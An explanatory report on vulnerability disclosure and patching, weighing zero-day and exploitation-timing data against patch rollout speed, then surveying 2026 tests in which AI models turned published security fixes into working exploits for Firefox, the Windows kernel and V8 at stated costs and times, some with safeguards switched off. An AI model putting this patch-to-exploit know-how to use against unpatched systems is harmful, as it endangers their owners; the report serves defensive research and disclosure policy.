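Some flaws are already under attack when they become public. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) found such cases in data from the antivirus company Symantec. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched download records from 11 million real computers for the first appearance of those files. For 18 flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, at least one file had appeared before the disclosure.

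These zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Once the flaws were public, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files each day, depending on the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras describe this as an increase in attacks of up to 100,000-fold. Some of the new variants were probably repackaged copies of the same exploit, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging could explain the whole increase.

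The 100,000-fold figure is a maximum, and the method probably overrepresents flaws whose attacks increased sharply. It could identify a flaw only if Symantec had linked that flaw to a known malicious file. Attackers who used a flaw quietly and dropped it after disclosure were less likely to leave such a file for Symantec to find. The data cover only Windows computers whose owners used Symantec's products and agreed to share information.

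The two numbers have opposite effects on Rescorla's argument. If private attacks last 312 days instead of the month assumed in the earlier example, secrecy is much more dangerous once an attacker finds the flaw. The chance of rediscovery needed to justify disclosure then falls from 50% to about 14% if attackers have an exploit on day 30, and from 71% to about 19% if they have one on day 1.

But those thresholds count days of exposure, not attacks. Before disclosure, attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. If public attacks are thousands of times more numerous and each does similar harm, Rescorla's inequality requires a chance of rediscovery close to 100%. But private attacks can do far more harm per victim. Stuxnet, which targeted industrial control systems, used four zero-day vulnerabilities. Private attacks can also be large. The Conficker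 worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected.

The jump in attacks does not show that anyone should have kept these 18 flaws secret, because attackers already knew about them. The size of the jump is a stronger reason for caution about publishing a flaw that no attacker has found.

### Exploit code and detection rules

Researchers publish exploit code like RiskSense's for relatively few flaws. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found public exploit code for about 4.1% of entries in the CVE list, the main international catalog of published vulnerabilities.

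The evidence that published exploit code leads to attacks is weak. Arora and colleagues found no significant difference in honeypot attacks between flaws with and without such code, but they also counted written explanations as exploit code and had too few attacks to detect a moderate effect. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared a public collection of demonstration exploits with the flaws that Symantec had seen in real attacks. The collection was not a reliable guide to which flaws were attacked. Flaws included in exploit kits, which criminals buy on the black market, were more likely to be attacked.

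Criminals' interest in an exploit seems more informative. According to *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), the odds that an exploit turned up in real attacks roughly tripled with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of market activity around the package containing it. This doesn't show that the market activity caused the attacks, because criminals take an interest in exploits that work well against common software.

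So most published exploits probably add little, but an average over thousands of flaws could easily hide a few exploits that matter a great deal. The RiskSense code that probably went into WannaCry may be one of them. To estimate the effect properly, researchers would need to compare similar flaws with and without published code, which is difficult because people do not choose at random which exploits to publish.

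A similar question applies to detection rules, also called signatures, which allow a detector on a network to recognize attempts to exploit a particular flaw. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) compared the release dates of these rules with the timing of attacks. They ran about 300 decoy servers at a time on Amazon's cloud, replacing each after about ten minutes, and collected traffic at 5 million internet addresses between March 2021 and March 2023. They then applied Cisco's detection rules to the recorded traffic and found 146,000 attempts to exploit 63 newly published flaws.

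A rule was available before the first attack for only 56% of the flaws, but 95% of all attack attempts came after a rule existed. The figures differ because attackers often struck a few days before the rule appeared and then kept trying for months. Counting attempts makes the rules look more protective. It is the better measure if every attempt is equally harmful, but it is less convincing if the early attempts are the ones that succeed. Half of the attempts made without a rule in place came within 30 days of publication.

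Cisco had a rule ready before publication for only eight of the 63 flaws, and a Cisco affiliate had discovered five of those eight. In many other cases the rule followed within ten days of publication, which suggests that Cisco could write rules quickly but had not received advance notice. Pauley and colleagues calculated that if the rules released up to 30 days after publication had been ready on the day of publication, the share of flaws with a rule before the first attack would have risen from a little over half to 65%. This assumes that users install rules immediately, but Cisco's non-commercial users received them 30 days late.

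It is harder to say whether a published rule helps attackers. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used software component, was disclosed in December 2021, and attackers soon sent variants of the attack that the early rules missed. They may have been responding to the rules or learning more about the flaw from public discussion. Pauley and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no comparable flaw without published rules.

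### Uncertain dates and missing flaws

A study of attacks before and after publication needs accurate dates for both the attacks and the publication, and these are often unavailable. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with patches on GitHub, a website where many developers share source code. For 97.1% of them, the developers had posted the fix before the flaw appeared in the CVE list. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147. An attack in that gap could have drawn on the fix, but a study that relied on the CVE date would count it as before disclosure and so underestimate how much the published fix had helped attackers.

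Errors in the dates of attacks can have the opposite effect. If a catalog lists an attack late, an attack that preceded publication can look like a response to it. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected public evidence on 3,758 flaws that attackers had used. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was the day a catalog of exploited vulnerabilities listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. In all, 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalog added or imported a backlog. In half of the cases that Pauley and colleagues could compare, their decoys recorded an attack more than 30 days before CISA's catalog listed the flaw.

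Patch dates are even scarcer. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found one for only 15.7% of the flaws. In an earlier version of their measurements, 40% of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates when someone published an exploit. They could correct this because they had kept the source of each date, which large statistical studies do not always do.

No database can include flaws that stay secret for good. Even the secret flaws in the 2002–2003 honeypot study were later published. Flaws that people find and report may be easier to discover or more useful to attackers than those nobody reports, so the attack data are a better guide to the harm after disclosure (*D*) than to the harm of secrecy (*W*).

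### Flaws found with AI

The studies of honeypots, company networks and antivirus data all predate AI models that can write exploits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is a more recent study of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It examines what happened when thirteen large participants began disclosing many more flaws in their own products. Attackers did not have Mythos, but they could read the disclosures.

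After the program began in April 2026, participants disclosed at least two thirds more flaws. Before then, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's published flaws within three months of publication. If the additional flaws had been equally useful to attackers, that number should have risen to about 11, but it stayed at about 6.5. Relative to 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have access, the share of participants' flaws exploited within three months fell by about two thirds from its earlier level of 1.9%.

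Public exploit code, by contrast, increased roughly in line with disclosures. A widely used system for predicting attacks also rated the new flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer the best return. If so, defenders can publish many more flaws without attackers exploiting proportionally more of them.

The result is encouraging but not very precise. According to Mosk, the counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate change, so they may not rule out even the rise to 11. Part of the fall in the exploited share is also to be expected even if attackers behave as before. Companies often learn of a zero-day because someone is attacking it, whereas scanning code usually finds flaws that nobody has used yet, so adding many flaws found by scanning lowers the share.

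Mosk counted exploited flaws, not victims. An attacker with more flaws to choose from could switch to a better one and do more damage without changing the count. The limited-capacity explanation also depends on exploits taking effort to write and use. If AI greatly reduces that effort, attackers may be able to exploit many of the disclosed flaws they now ignore.

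## How fast attackers exploit and defenders patch

A patch helps defenders more if most systems have it before attackers exploit the flaw. Security companies publish figures on how fast attackers exploit flaws and how fast defenders fix them, but the two aren't directly comparable because they cover different flaws and different computers, and start counting on different days. In 2025, attackers first used a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out, while a typical large organization took about three months to deal with half of its exploited flaws.

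### What a negative time to exploit means

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures time to exploit by counting the days from a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. An attack that comes before the patch counts as a negative number. The average has fallen steadily:

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
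| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The first two figures appear in SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, the next two in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the 2024 figure in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 2025 estimate comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

These averages mix zero-days with N-days. Of the 138 flaws Mandiant studied in 2023, attackers used 97 before a patch existed (zero-days) and 41 only afterward (N-days). Suppose attacks on the zero-days began an average of 10 days before the patch. For the overall average to be 5 days, attacks on the N-days must have begun an average of about 40 days after the patch. If investigators then discovered that the zero-day attacks had started 17 days earlier than they thought, the overall average would drop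 to −7 days, but owners would still have had about 40 days to install the N-day patches.

A single flaw can also change the average a lot. The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before Microsoft released a patch, so its time to exploit under Mandiant's method is below −1,800 days. Adding it to the 2023 group would have changed the average from 5 days to about −8, even though owners of Windows computers had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry.

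So a patch can come too late for the first victims and still protect nearly everyone else. In 2025 at least two groups attacked Microsoft SharePoint servers through a zero-day, and Help Net Security reports that three more groups attacked after the patches shipped in late July. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups began exploiting a flaw in SAP's business software after SAP released a patch. Owners who installed these patches promptly were protected against the later groups. Those groups may also have learned what to attack from the patches or the publicity around them, but an average based on the first attack can't show whether they did.

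The average fell partly because the mix of flaws changed. According to Breaker Rolfe (2024), zero-days rose from 62% of the total in 2021 and 2022 to 70% in 2023. Attackers also began exploiting N-days sooner. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that they exploited 12% of the 2023 N-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. If N-days were 38% of the flaws in 2021 and 2022 and a quarter of those took six months or more, the slow cases alone added at least 17 days to the average. Having so few of them in 2023 could account for about half of the drop from 32 days to 5.

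Some slow cases may be missing because Mandiant had published its analysis of 2023 by October 2024, too early to include a flaw from late 2023 that attackers first used in 2025. Companies have also become better at noticing zero-day attacks, and CPO Magazine suggests that the jump in 2023 may partly reflect attacks that would have gone unnoticed in earlier years.

AI agents can't be why the average crossed zero, because that happened in 2024, before they were common. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Very fast attacks are older still, and an early Mandiant analysis on the Google Cloud website lists two flaws from 2018 that attackers exploited within hours of the patch.

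Other trackers give very different figures for the same year. The security firm Flashpoint put the average time from disclosure to first exploitation at 44 days in 2025, down from 115 in 2024. VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, reported a median of 120 days. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, estimated an average of one week. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that the dashboard estimates one day for 2026 and projects one minute for 2027. Most of these trackers show attackers getting faster, so the trend is fairly well supported. The number of days depends mostly on which flaws a tracker includes and when it starts counting.

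### How few flaws attackers use

All these averages exclude the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked. The CVE list had more than 320,000 entries by March 2026, according to *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's. CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities had about 1,500, less than half a percent of that number.

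CISA's catalog includes only flaws with clear instructions for fixing them. VulnCheck's broader list gained 884 flaws in 2025, of which 47.7% had CVE numbers from that year (VulnCheck, 2026). That is about 420 of the nearly 48,000 flaws published in 2025, or 0.9%. The share will grow as attackers exploit more of them.

Published flaws have recently increased much faster than exploited ones. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws added to the list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Many of the 495 were old, so this ratio isn't the share of new flaws that attackers used. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. These figures agree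 with Mosk's finding that attacks on participants' products did not increase in proportion to the flaws disclosed, though many of the AI-found flaws are recent and attackers may still use them.

Attackers never use most of the flaws they could learn about from patches, so for most patches the disclosure makes little difference. The few flaws they do use cause a great deal of harm. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on more than 22,000 breaches, found that exploiting a vulnerability had become the most common way in, at 31%. System owners would gain a lot if they could tell in advance which flaws attackers would exploit.

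Knowing that exploit code exists for a flaw does little to help defenders choose which flaws to patch. In 2025, VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 of that year's flaws, more than a fifth of the total, but much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work or was misleading. Even in 2023, before most of that growth, Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72% of the flaws with public exploit code.

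VulnCheck's counts also show when attackers got to the flaws they did use:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Suppose every flaw has a patch on the day the flaw is published, and an owner installs each patch by day 31. In the first half of 2026, this owner would have patched 61% of the flaws before the first known attack. For another 23%, even patching on the day of publication might not have beaten the first attack. For the remaining 15%, patching sooner than day 31 could have beaten the first attack.

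A fresh patch or announcement is most likely to have helped attackers in that middle group, which grew from 9% to 15%. The median time to exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. But VulnCheck found no surge in early exploitation overall. Of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days, about as many as in its comparison groups from 2024 and 2025. Catalog dates are often late, so patching within a month may prevent fewer attacks than the table suggests.

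### How quickly organizations patch

The most widely quoted figure for defenders comes from an October 2026 Moody's report, described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The report put the median time to patch at 87 days for known exploited vulnerabilities and 107 days for others. The data come from February 2026, so the 87-day figure is weak evidence of how quickly owners patched after AI began to find flaws in bulk.

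Moody's had given the same medians in April, with more detail on the method. It looked at about 9,500 organizations that issue debt, using data from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for weaknesses. Bitsight can see about 35% of the flaws in CISA's catalog from outside. Moody's measured the time from when Bitsight first detected a flaw at an organization to when it could no longer see it. (Poireault instead describes the period as starting at disclosure.) The period can therefore end because the owner installed the patch, unplugged the machine or moved it behind a firewall. Anyone who patched before Bitsight detected the flaw isn't counted, which makes defenders look slower than they are.

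Organizations gave priority to the most dangerous flaws. For those used in ransomware attacks, the median was 59 days. But in a typical month of 2025, close to 40% of the organizations had an exploited flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days, and more than a quarter had one visible for over a year.

Verizon found that organizations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to completely fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop, the figures cover more than 13,000 organizations, and the repair time starts when the flaw is detected.

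Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with patching data, reports a median of only 9 days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each appearance of a flaw on a system separately, whereas Verizon's 43 days run until an organization has fixed the flaw everywhere. A company with the same flaw on 1,000 computers might fix 500 of them in 9 days and take another 34 days to finish the rest, which would match both figures. The last unpatched computer matters more when an attacker needs only one way in, while a worm's spread depends on how many computers are still vulnerable.

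Qualys also found that in 2025, 35% of instances were still unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% formed a long tail that showed no sign of being patched. (The exposure model used earlier roughly matches the 28-day figure if half of the owners who ever patch do so in a little over two weeks.) Owners had patched another 12.1% of instances before CISA listed the flaw.

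Abbasi argues that defenders worked as hard as before but fell behind because they had more to fix. Instances in Qualys's data rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year, and owners closed more of them than ever. The argument is plausible, and Verizon's finding that the median organization had 50% more of these flaws to patch supports it. Abbasi concludes that only automated fixing can close the gap. Qualys hopes to sell automated fixing, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

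Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing organizations' updates, has a much faster schedule, under which 90% of enrolled devices are offered a patch in about seven days. Installation may take longer than the schedule suggests, since a device may be switched off or waiting for a restart. Organizations that enroll are also probably better at patching than those that don't. Still, the schedule shows that distributing a patch need not take months.

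| Figure | What it covers | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 days (mean) | Flaws that attackers are known to have used | Patch release | First known attack on anyone |
| 87 days (median) | Exploited flaws visible from outside at 9,500 debt issuers | First detection from outside | Flaw no longer visible |
| 43 days (median) | Flaws in CISA's catalog at 13,000 organizations | Detection | Organization has fixed every instance |
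| 9 days (median) | Single instances of those flaws in Qualys's data | Detection | Owner has fixed that instance |
| About 7 days (90% of devices) | Devices enrolled in Windows Autopatch | Patch release | Microsoft has offered the patch |

The 94-day gap between −7 and 87 is not a reliable measure of attackers' head start. The −7 marks the first attack on anyone, perhaps by a spy agency with a single target, and most organizations would not face an attack until later, if ever. The 87 days begin when Bitsight notices a flaw, which may be well after the patch came out. The averages also don't show whether the organizations that patch slowly are the ones attackers want to target.

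To compare the two sides properly, researchers have to follow the same flaws on the same computers. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) did this for 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, including browsers and document readers, using five years of Symantec data from 8.4 million computers. When an exploit came out, the median share of vulnerable computers already patched was at most 14%. This is much stronger evidence than any comparison of averages that exploits came out faster than computers were patched. But the study is more than a decade old, and browsers in particular now update themselves more reliably.

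### Why patches arrive late or never

Some delay is deliberate, because organizations want to test patches first. Windows Autopatch installs updates in stages so that problems show up before every machine has the update. Machines in the last stage are safer from bad patches but stay exposed to attackers for longer.

Downtime is a bigger obstacle to patching where computers run physical equipment. Moody's cites NIST's guidance that updates in factories require extensive testing, must fit into maintenance windows and can interrupt production. Routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network have a similar problem, since switching one off can disconnect a whole office. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports that organizations often install these devices and then forget about them. Tenable (2025) found that edge devices and virtual private networks accounted for 22% of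 breaches that began with a known vulnerability, up from 3% a year earlier, and that owners often took months to patch them.

In an average month, 78% of the organizations with the most internet-facing systems had an exploited flaw at least 45 days old, compared with 7.2% of those with the fewest. Much of this gap could exist even if large organizations are just as careful, because they have more systems that could give attackers a way in. If every system has a 1% chance of being out of date, an organization with 7 systems has about a 7% chance of having at least one out-of-date system, and an organization with 150 systems has a 78% chance.

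Size explains only part of the difference. Among the organizations with the largest networks, Moody's still found more old flaws in Japan and fewer in Australia. It also found them at 85% of Japanese non-financial companies but only 41% of Japanese financial institutions. Moody's attributes the differences partly to aging systems and partly to regulation, since bank supervisors can demand that banks patch. The data don't show how much each cause contributes, but both fit what happened at the NHS, where nobody could demand patching.

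When several products contain the same code, each maker has to release its own patch for a flaw in it, so some users wait longer for a fix. Nappa and colleagues studied 80 flaws in code that two programs shared and found that the second patch came a median of 11 days after the first, and as many as 118 days after. Anyone who examined the first patch could learn about the flaw in the second program before its users could fix it. Many users also patched one program and left the other vulnerable, so a computer could seem up to date and still be open to attack.

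A similar gap can occur within a single project. Open-source developers usually fix a flaw first in the version they are working on, then have to copy the fix into older releases that people still use (backporting). In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes well-known projects whose developers fixed serious flaws in the working version but never in the latest release. The developers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. But backporting is largely manual, small teams tend to prefer building features, and some projects had backporting tools that nobody used. Nisimi said an automated search found thousands of missing backports.

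Nisimi didn't say how many of these gaps attackers could exploit. But for those they can, disclosing the fix does almost nothing for defenders, because attackers can read it while even users who install every release remain vulnerable. Measurements of how fast owners patch miss this problem because the owners have nothing to install.

Automatic updates reduce the delays caused by owners not getting around to patching. Nappa and colleagues found that programs that updated automatically had significantly shorter median patching times. Security analysts' computers also got patches sooner, which suggests that attention can partly substitute for automation. But an automatic updater updates only its own program and may leave an old copy elsewhere on the computer. Nappa and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit installed programs that people hardly ever used.

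An updater can't help a device whose maker has stopped issuing patches. The owner can only replace the device, disconnect it or put some other protection in front of it. In early 2026 CISA issued a directive specifically about edge devices that no longer receive patches. Other machines stay unpatched because nobody remembers that they exist.

Attackers do exploit old flaws that remain unpatched. In 55 of VulnCheck's 495 cases from the first half of 2026, the first evidence of exploitation came more than four years after publication. But Schneier's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* quotes a finding by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that attackers have the most success within two years of disclosure and that a flaw becomes less useful to them as owners patch their systems.

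## Controlled tests of turning patches into exploits

Researchers can directly measure how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit by giving an AI model the patch and checking what it builds. The date of a real attack doesn't show this, because the attacker may have waited, worked on other flaws first or gone unnoticed for a while. In several such tests in 2026, the best models produced exploits within hours or a couple of days, usually for no more than a few thousand dollars each.

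Someone searching a program for flaws may have to examine millions of lines of code without knowing whether it contains any. A security patch is good evidence of one, and comparing the code before and after the patch, known as patch diffing, shows roughly where the flaw is. The change may also suggest what went wrong, since many patches add a missing check. Anyone can compare the source code of open-source software. With closed software such as Windows, they have to compare compiled programs, which lack most of the names and comments that make code readable.

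### Tests before 2026

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, generated exploits from patches for five Microsoft programs long before AI agents existed. Their software usually took a few minutes, and less than 30 seconds in the fastest case. They argued that anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit". This worried them because Windows Update took about a day to reach 80% of the computers that checked for a patch, so the first people to receive it could attack the others before they had a chance to install it.

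Errata Security replied in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that these were not working exploits and that the method automated only one of many steps. The objection is partly right. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made the unpatched program behave unsafely, including one that only froze the computer. They did take control in three of the five cases, but the method was limited to flaws that a patch fixes by adding a check. Later researchers usually separate triggering a flaw, which often just crashes the program, from exploiting it to gain unauthorized access.

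Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested ten AI models on 15 publicly known flaws, many of them in web software. Given the public description of each flaw and five attempts at it, GPT-4 exploited 13 (87%), and the other nine models exploited none. A single GPT-4 attempt worked 40% of the time, at an average cost of $8.80 per success. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one, so the descriptions seem to have helped with more than finding the flaws.

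The sample was small, and GPT-4 could search the web, where it might have found instructions for some of the flaws. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) cites a later test on web software, CVE-Bench, in which the best agents exploited at most 13% of the flaws. The 87% figure is therefore a poor guide to what models could generally do at the time. Fang and colleagues also supplied descriptions rather than patches, so they did not test patch diffing.

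### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues published a much more direct test. They gave six Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. The models saw the source code changes but had no internet access. They first had to crash the unpatched engine without crashing the patched one, and then turn the crash into an exploit that could read a file the engine was not allowed to open.

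Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 took 40 minutes or less. It built eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. An attacker could have used that first exploit for about 18 days before Mozilla released the patched version of Firefox. Xiao and colleagues timed each flaw separately and counted the fastest of three attempts, so an attacker would have to work on all the flaws at once to finish in 12 hours.

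The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026. The models had to work from compiled programs and Microsoft's short public advisories. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It built full exploits for eight, each giving an ordinary user complete control of the computer. The exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and all were ready before Windows Autopatch would have delivered the patches to any device.

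The models Anthropic already offered to the public were nearly as good at triggering flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the Firefox flaws and exploited two. On Windows it triggered 15 and came close to a full exploit several times, but never completed one. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each exploited one Firefox flaw. The tests ran with the safeguards off, so they show what someone could do after getting around the safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could do. The public models were also improving quickly, since Opus 4.5 had triggered only two of the Firefox flaws.

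Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which system owners can use to prioritize patches. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, compared with five of the other seven, and it built a full exploit for a flaw rated "unlikely". The ratings did not predict which flaws the model could trigger. They may still help predict which flaws attackers will use, because a crash is not an exploit and attackers ignore many flaws they could exploit.

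### What these tests leave out

Xiao and colleagues tested only exploit-writing. Attackers also have to find vulnerable systems, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues plausibly argue that exploit-writing was the step that most depended on scarce experts. If exploits become easier to write, the other steps will take up a larger share of an attack's time and cost. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that AI agents can do some of that work too, and describes agents gathering a list of targets in the PaperCut attacks of August 2026.

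The tests were also easier than a complete attack would be. The Firefox tests used a stand-alone copy of the JavaScript engine, without the protections that the full browser places between a web page and the user's files. All 21 Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the computer. An attacker starting from outside would need to combine exploits like these with others.

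Anthropic tested its own model and benefits commercially if people think the model is unusually capable. The scoring leaves fairly little room for exaggeration, because a program either gains full control of a fresh copy of Windows or doesn't. Anthropic had more freedom to choose the software, the flaws and the number of attempts, so independent tests on other targets are more useful than rechecking the same results.

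The study also had no comparison group without patches, and Mythos Preview might have found some of these flaws without them. The results therefore show how fast a model can turn a patch into an exploit, but not how much the patch helped.

### Tests by other researchers

Lee and Brumley ran the most similar test, on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. (Brumley had also led the 2008 study.) They supplied the patches and left all of V8's usual protections on. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws. Of eight publicly available models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded, fully exploiting one flaw when run in OpenAI's own agent software. With occasional hints, the totals rose to 21 and two, according to the news site The Decoder. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the results to Lee and Brumley to verify, so the test was not entirely independent.

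*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The models received an input that triggered each flaw, but not the patch. With up to two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.4, exploited 54. These results are useful here mainly because they show that another company's model was not far behind Mythos Preview. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the authors, although the academic authors designed the test.

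*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November on 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects, giving them only the compiled programs. GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of the flaws and exploited 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 but exploited only six, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none. GPT-5.6 took about two hours and $28 per flaw, or roughly $140 per successful exploit.

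| Test | What the model received | Flaws exploited by the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Patch as source code | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Compiled patch and advisory | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Lee and Brumley, V8 | Patch as source code and description | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Wang and colleagues, mixed software | Triggering input, no patch | 157 of 898 (17%) |
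| Wijayadi and colleagues, mixed software | Compiled patch | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Mythos Preview had the best result in every row except the last, which GPT-5.6 led. Its success rate was about the same in all three tests that gave it the patch, which makes it less likely that Anthropic picked unusually easy flaws. The last two rows may make exploitation look easier than it is, because the researchers had switched off protections that most software uses. When Wijayadi and colleagues switched these on and repeated the 20 tasks that GPT-5.6 had solved, the model solved only two. Some of that drop was probably chance, since GPT-5.6 also failed some tasks it had solved before when they were repeated unchanged. Protections of this kind work even on flaws that nobody has found yet, but they did not stop Mythos Preview from exploiting 18 of the V8 flaws.

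### How much the patch helps

Wijayadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 the same 20 flaws with and without the patched program, a comparison that Anthropic's study lacked. With the patched program, the model triggered 18 flaws instead of 11, exploited five instead of two, and cost slightly less to run. The three additional exploits could easily be due to chance. The increase in triggered flaws is stronger evidence that the patch helped the model find the problem.

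They then read the records of all 26 successful exploits by the models they tested. In 17, the patch pointed directly to the flaw that the model exploited. In another seven, it helped indirectly. In some of those, the model rated the patched flaw as of little use and searched the old version for a better one. Patches can therefore help an attacker even when the flaws they fix are not worth exploiting.

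The message developers write to explain a fix can be as informative as the code. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model the fixes for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. The model triggered 56 of the flaws, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per flaw. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the code, it triggered 39. It triggered 52 in a repeat of the original test, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Removing the message made no overall difference for the 13 fixes where developers had not acknowledged the flaw in the message.

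This suggests that vaguer messages would slow attackers down, but the model still triggered more than a third of the flaws without any message. Vaguer messages would also hurt defenders, because developers who backport fixes to older releases would be more likely to miss an important one if it wasn't labeled as a security fix.

Attackers may not need a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy, who found that AI agents could locate one flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before a public patch existed. This is one person's experience with one flaw, but if it is typical, delaying a patch will not keep a flaw secret once people know roughly what the problem is.

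### An attack on the full Firefox browser

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether an attacker without access to Mythos could break into the complete Firefox browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. They gave it fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped to users. GLM 5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. In each case, visiting a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the visitor's computer.

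Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Epoch had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, so a newcomer could not have repeated the result for $1,000. But an attacker would have to pay most of that initial cost only once. None of the companies that ran the model for Epoch blocked the work.

These tests address two of the main objections to Anthropic's study, since Epoch attacked the whole browser and used a model it did not make. Attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past browser protections that the test of the stand-alone engine had left out. The published fix was therefore important to the attack on Firefox but not enough by itself. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on October 27 after Epoch reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. Epoch spent about another $100,000 attacking Chrome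 without success.

Withholding Mythos Preview from the public probably delayed such attacks by months rather than years. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent open-weight models, including GLM 5.3's predecessor, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

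### Shorter gaps and defensive uses

Mozilla has responded by moving Firefox's minor updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, according to Xiao and colleagues. If every fix went into the next weekly release, fixes would be public for an average of three and a half days before users could install them, compared with a median of 19 days for the patches in Anthropic's study.

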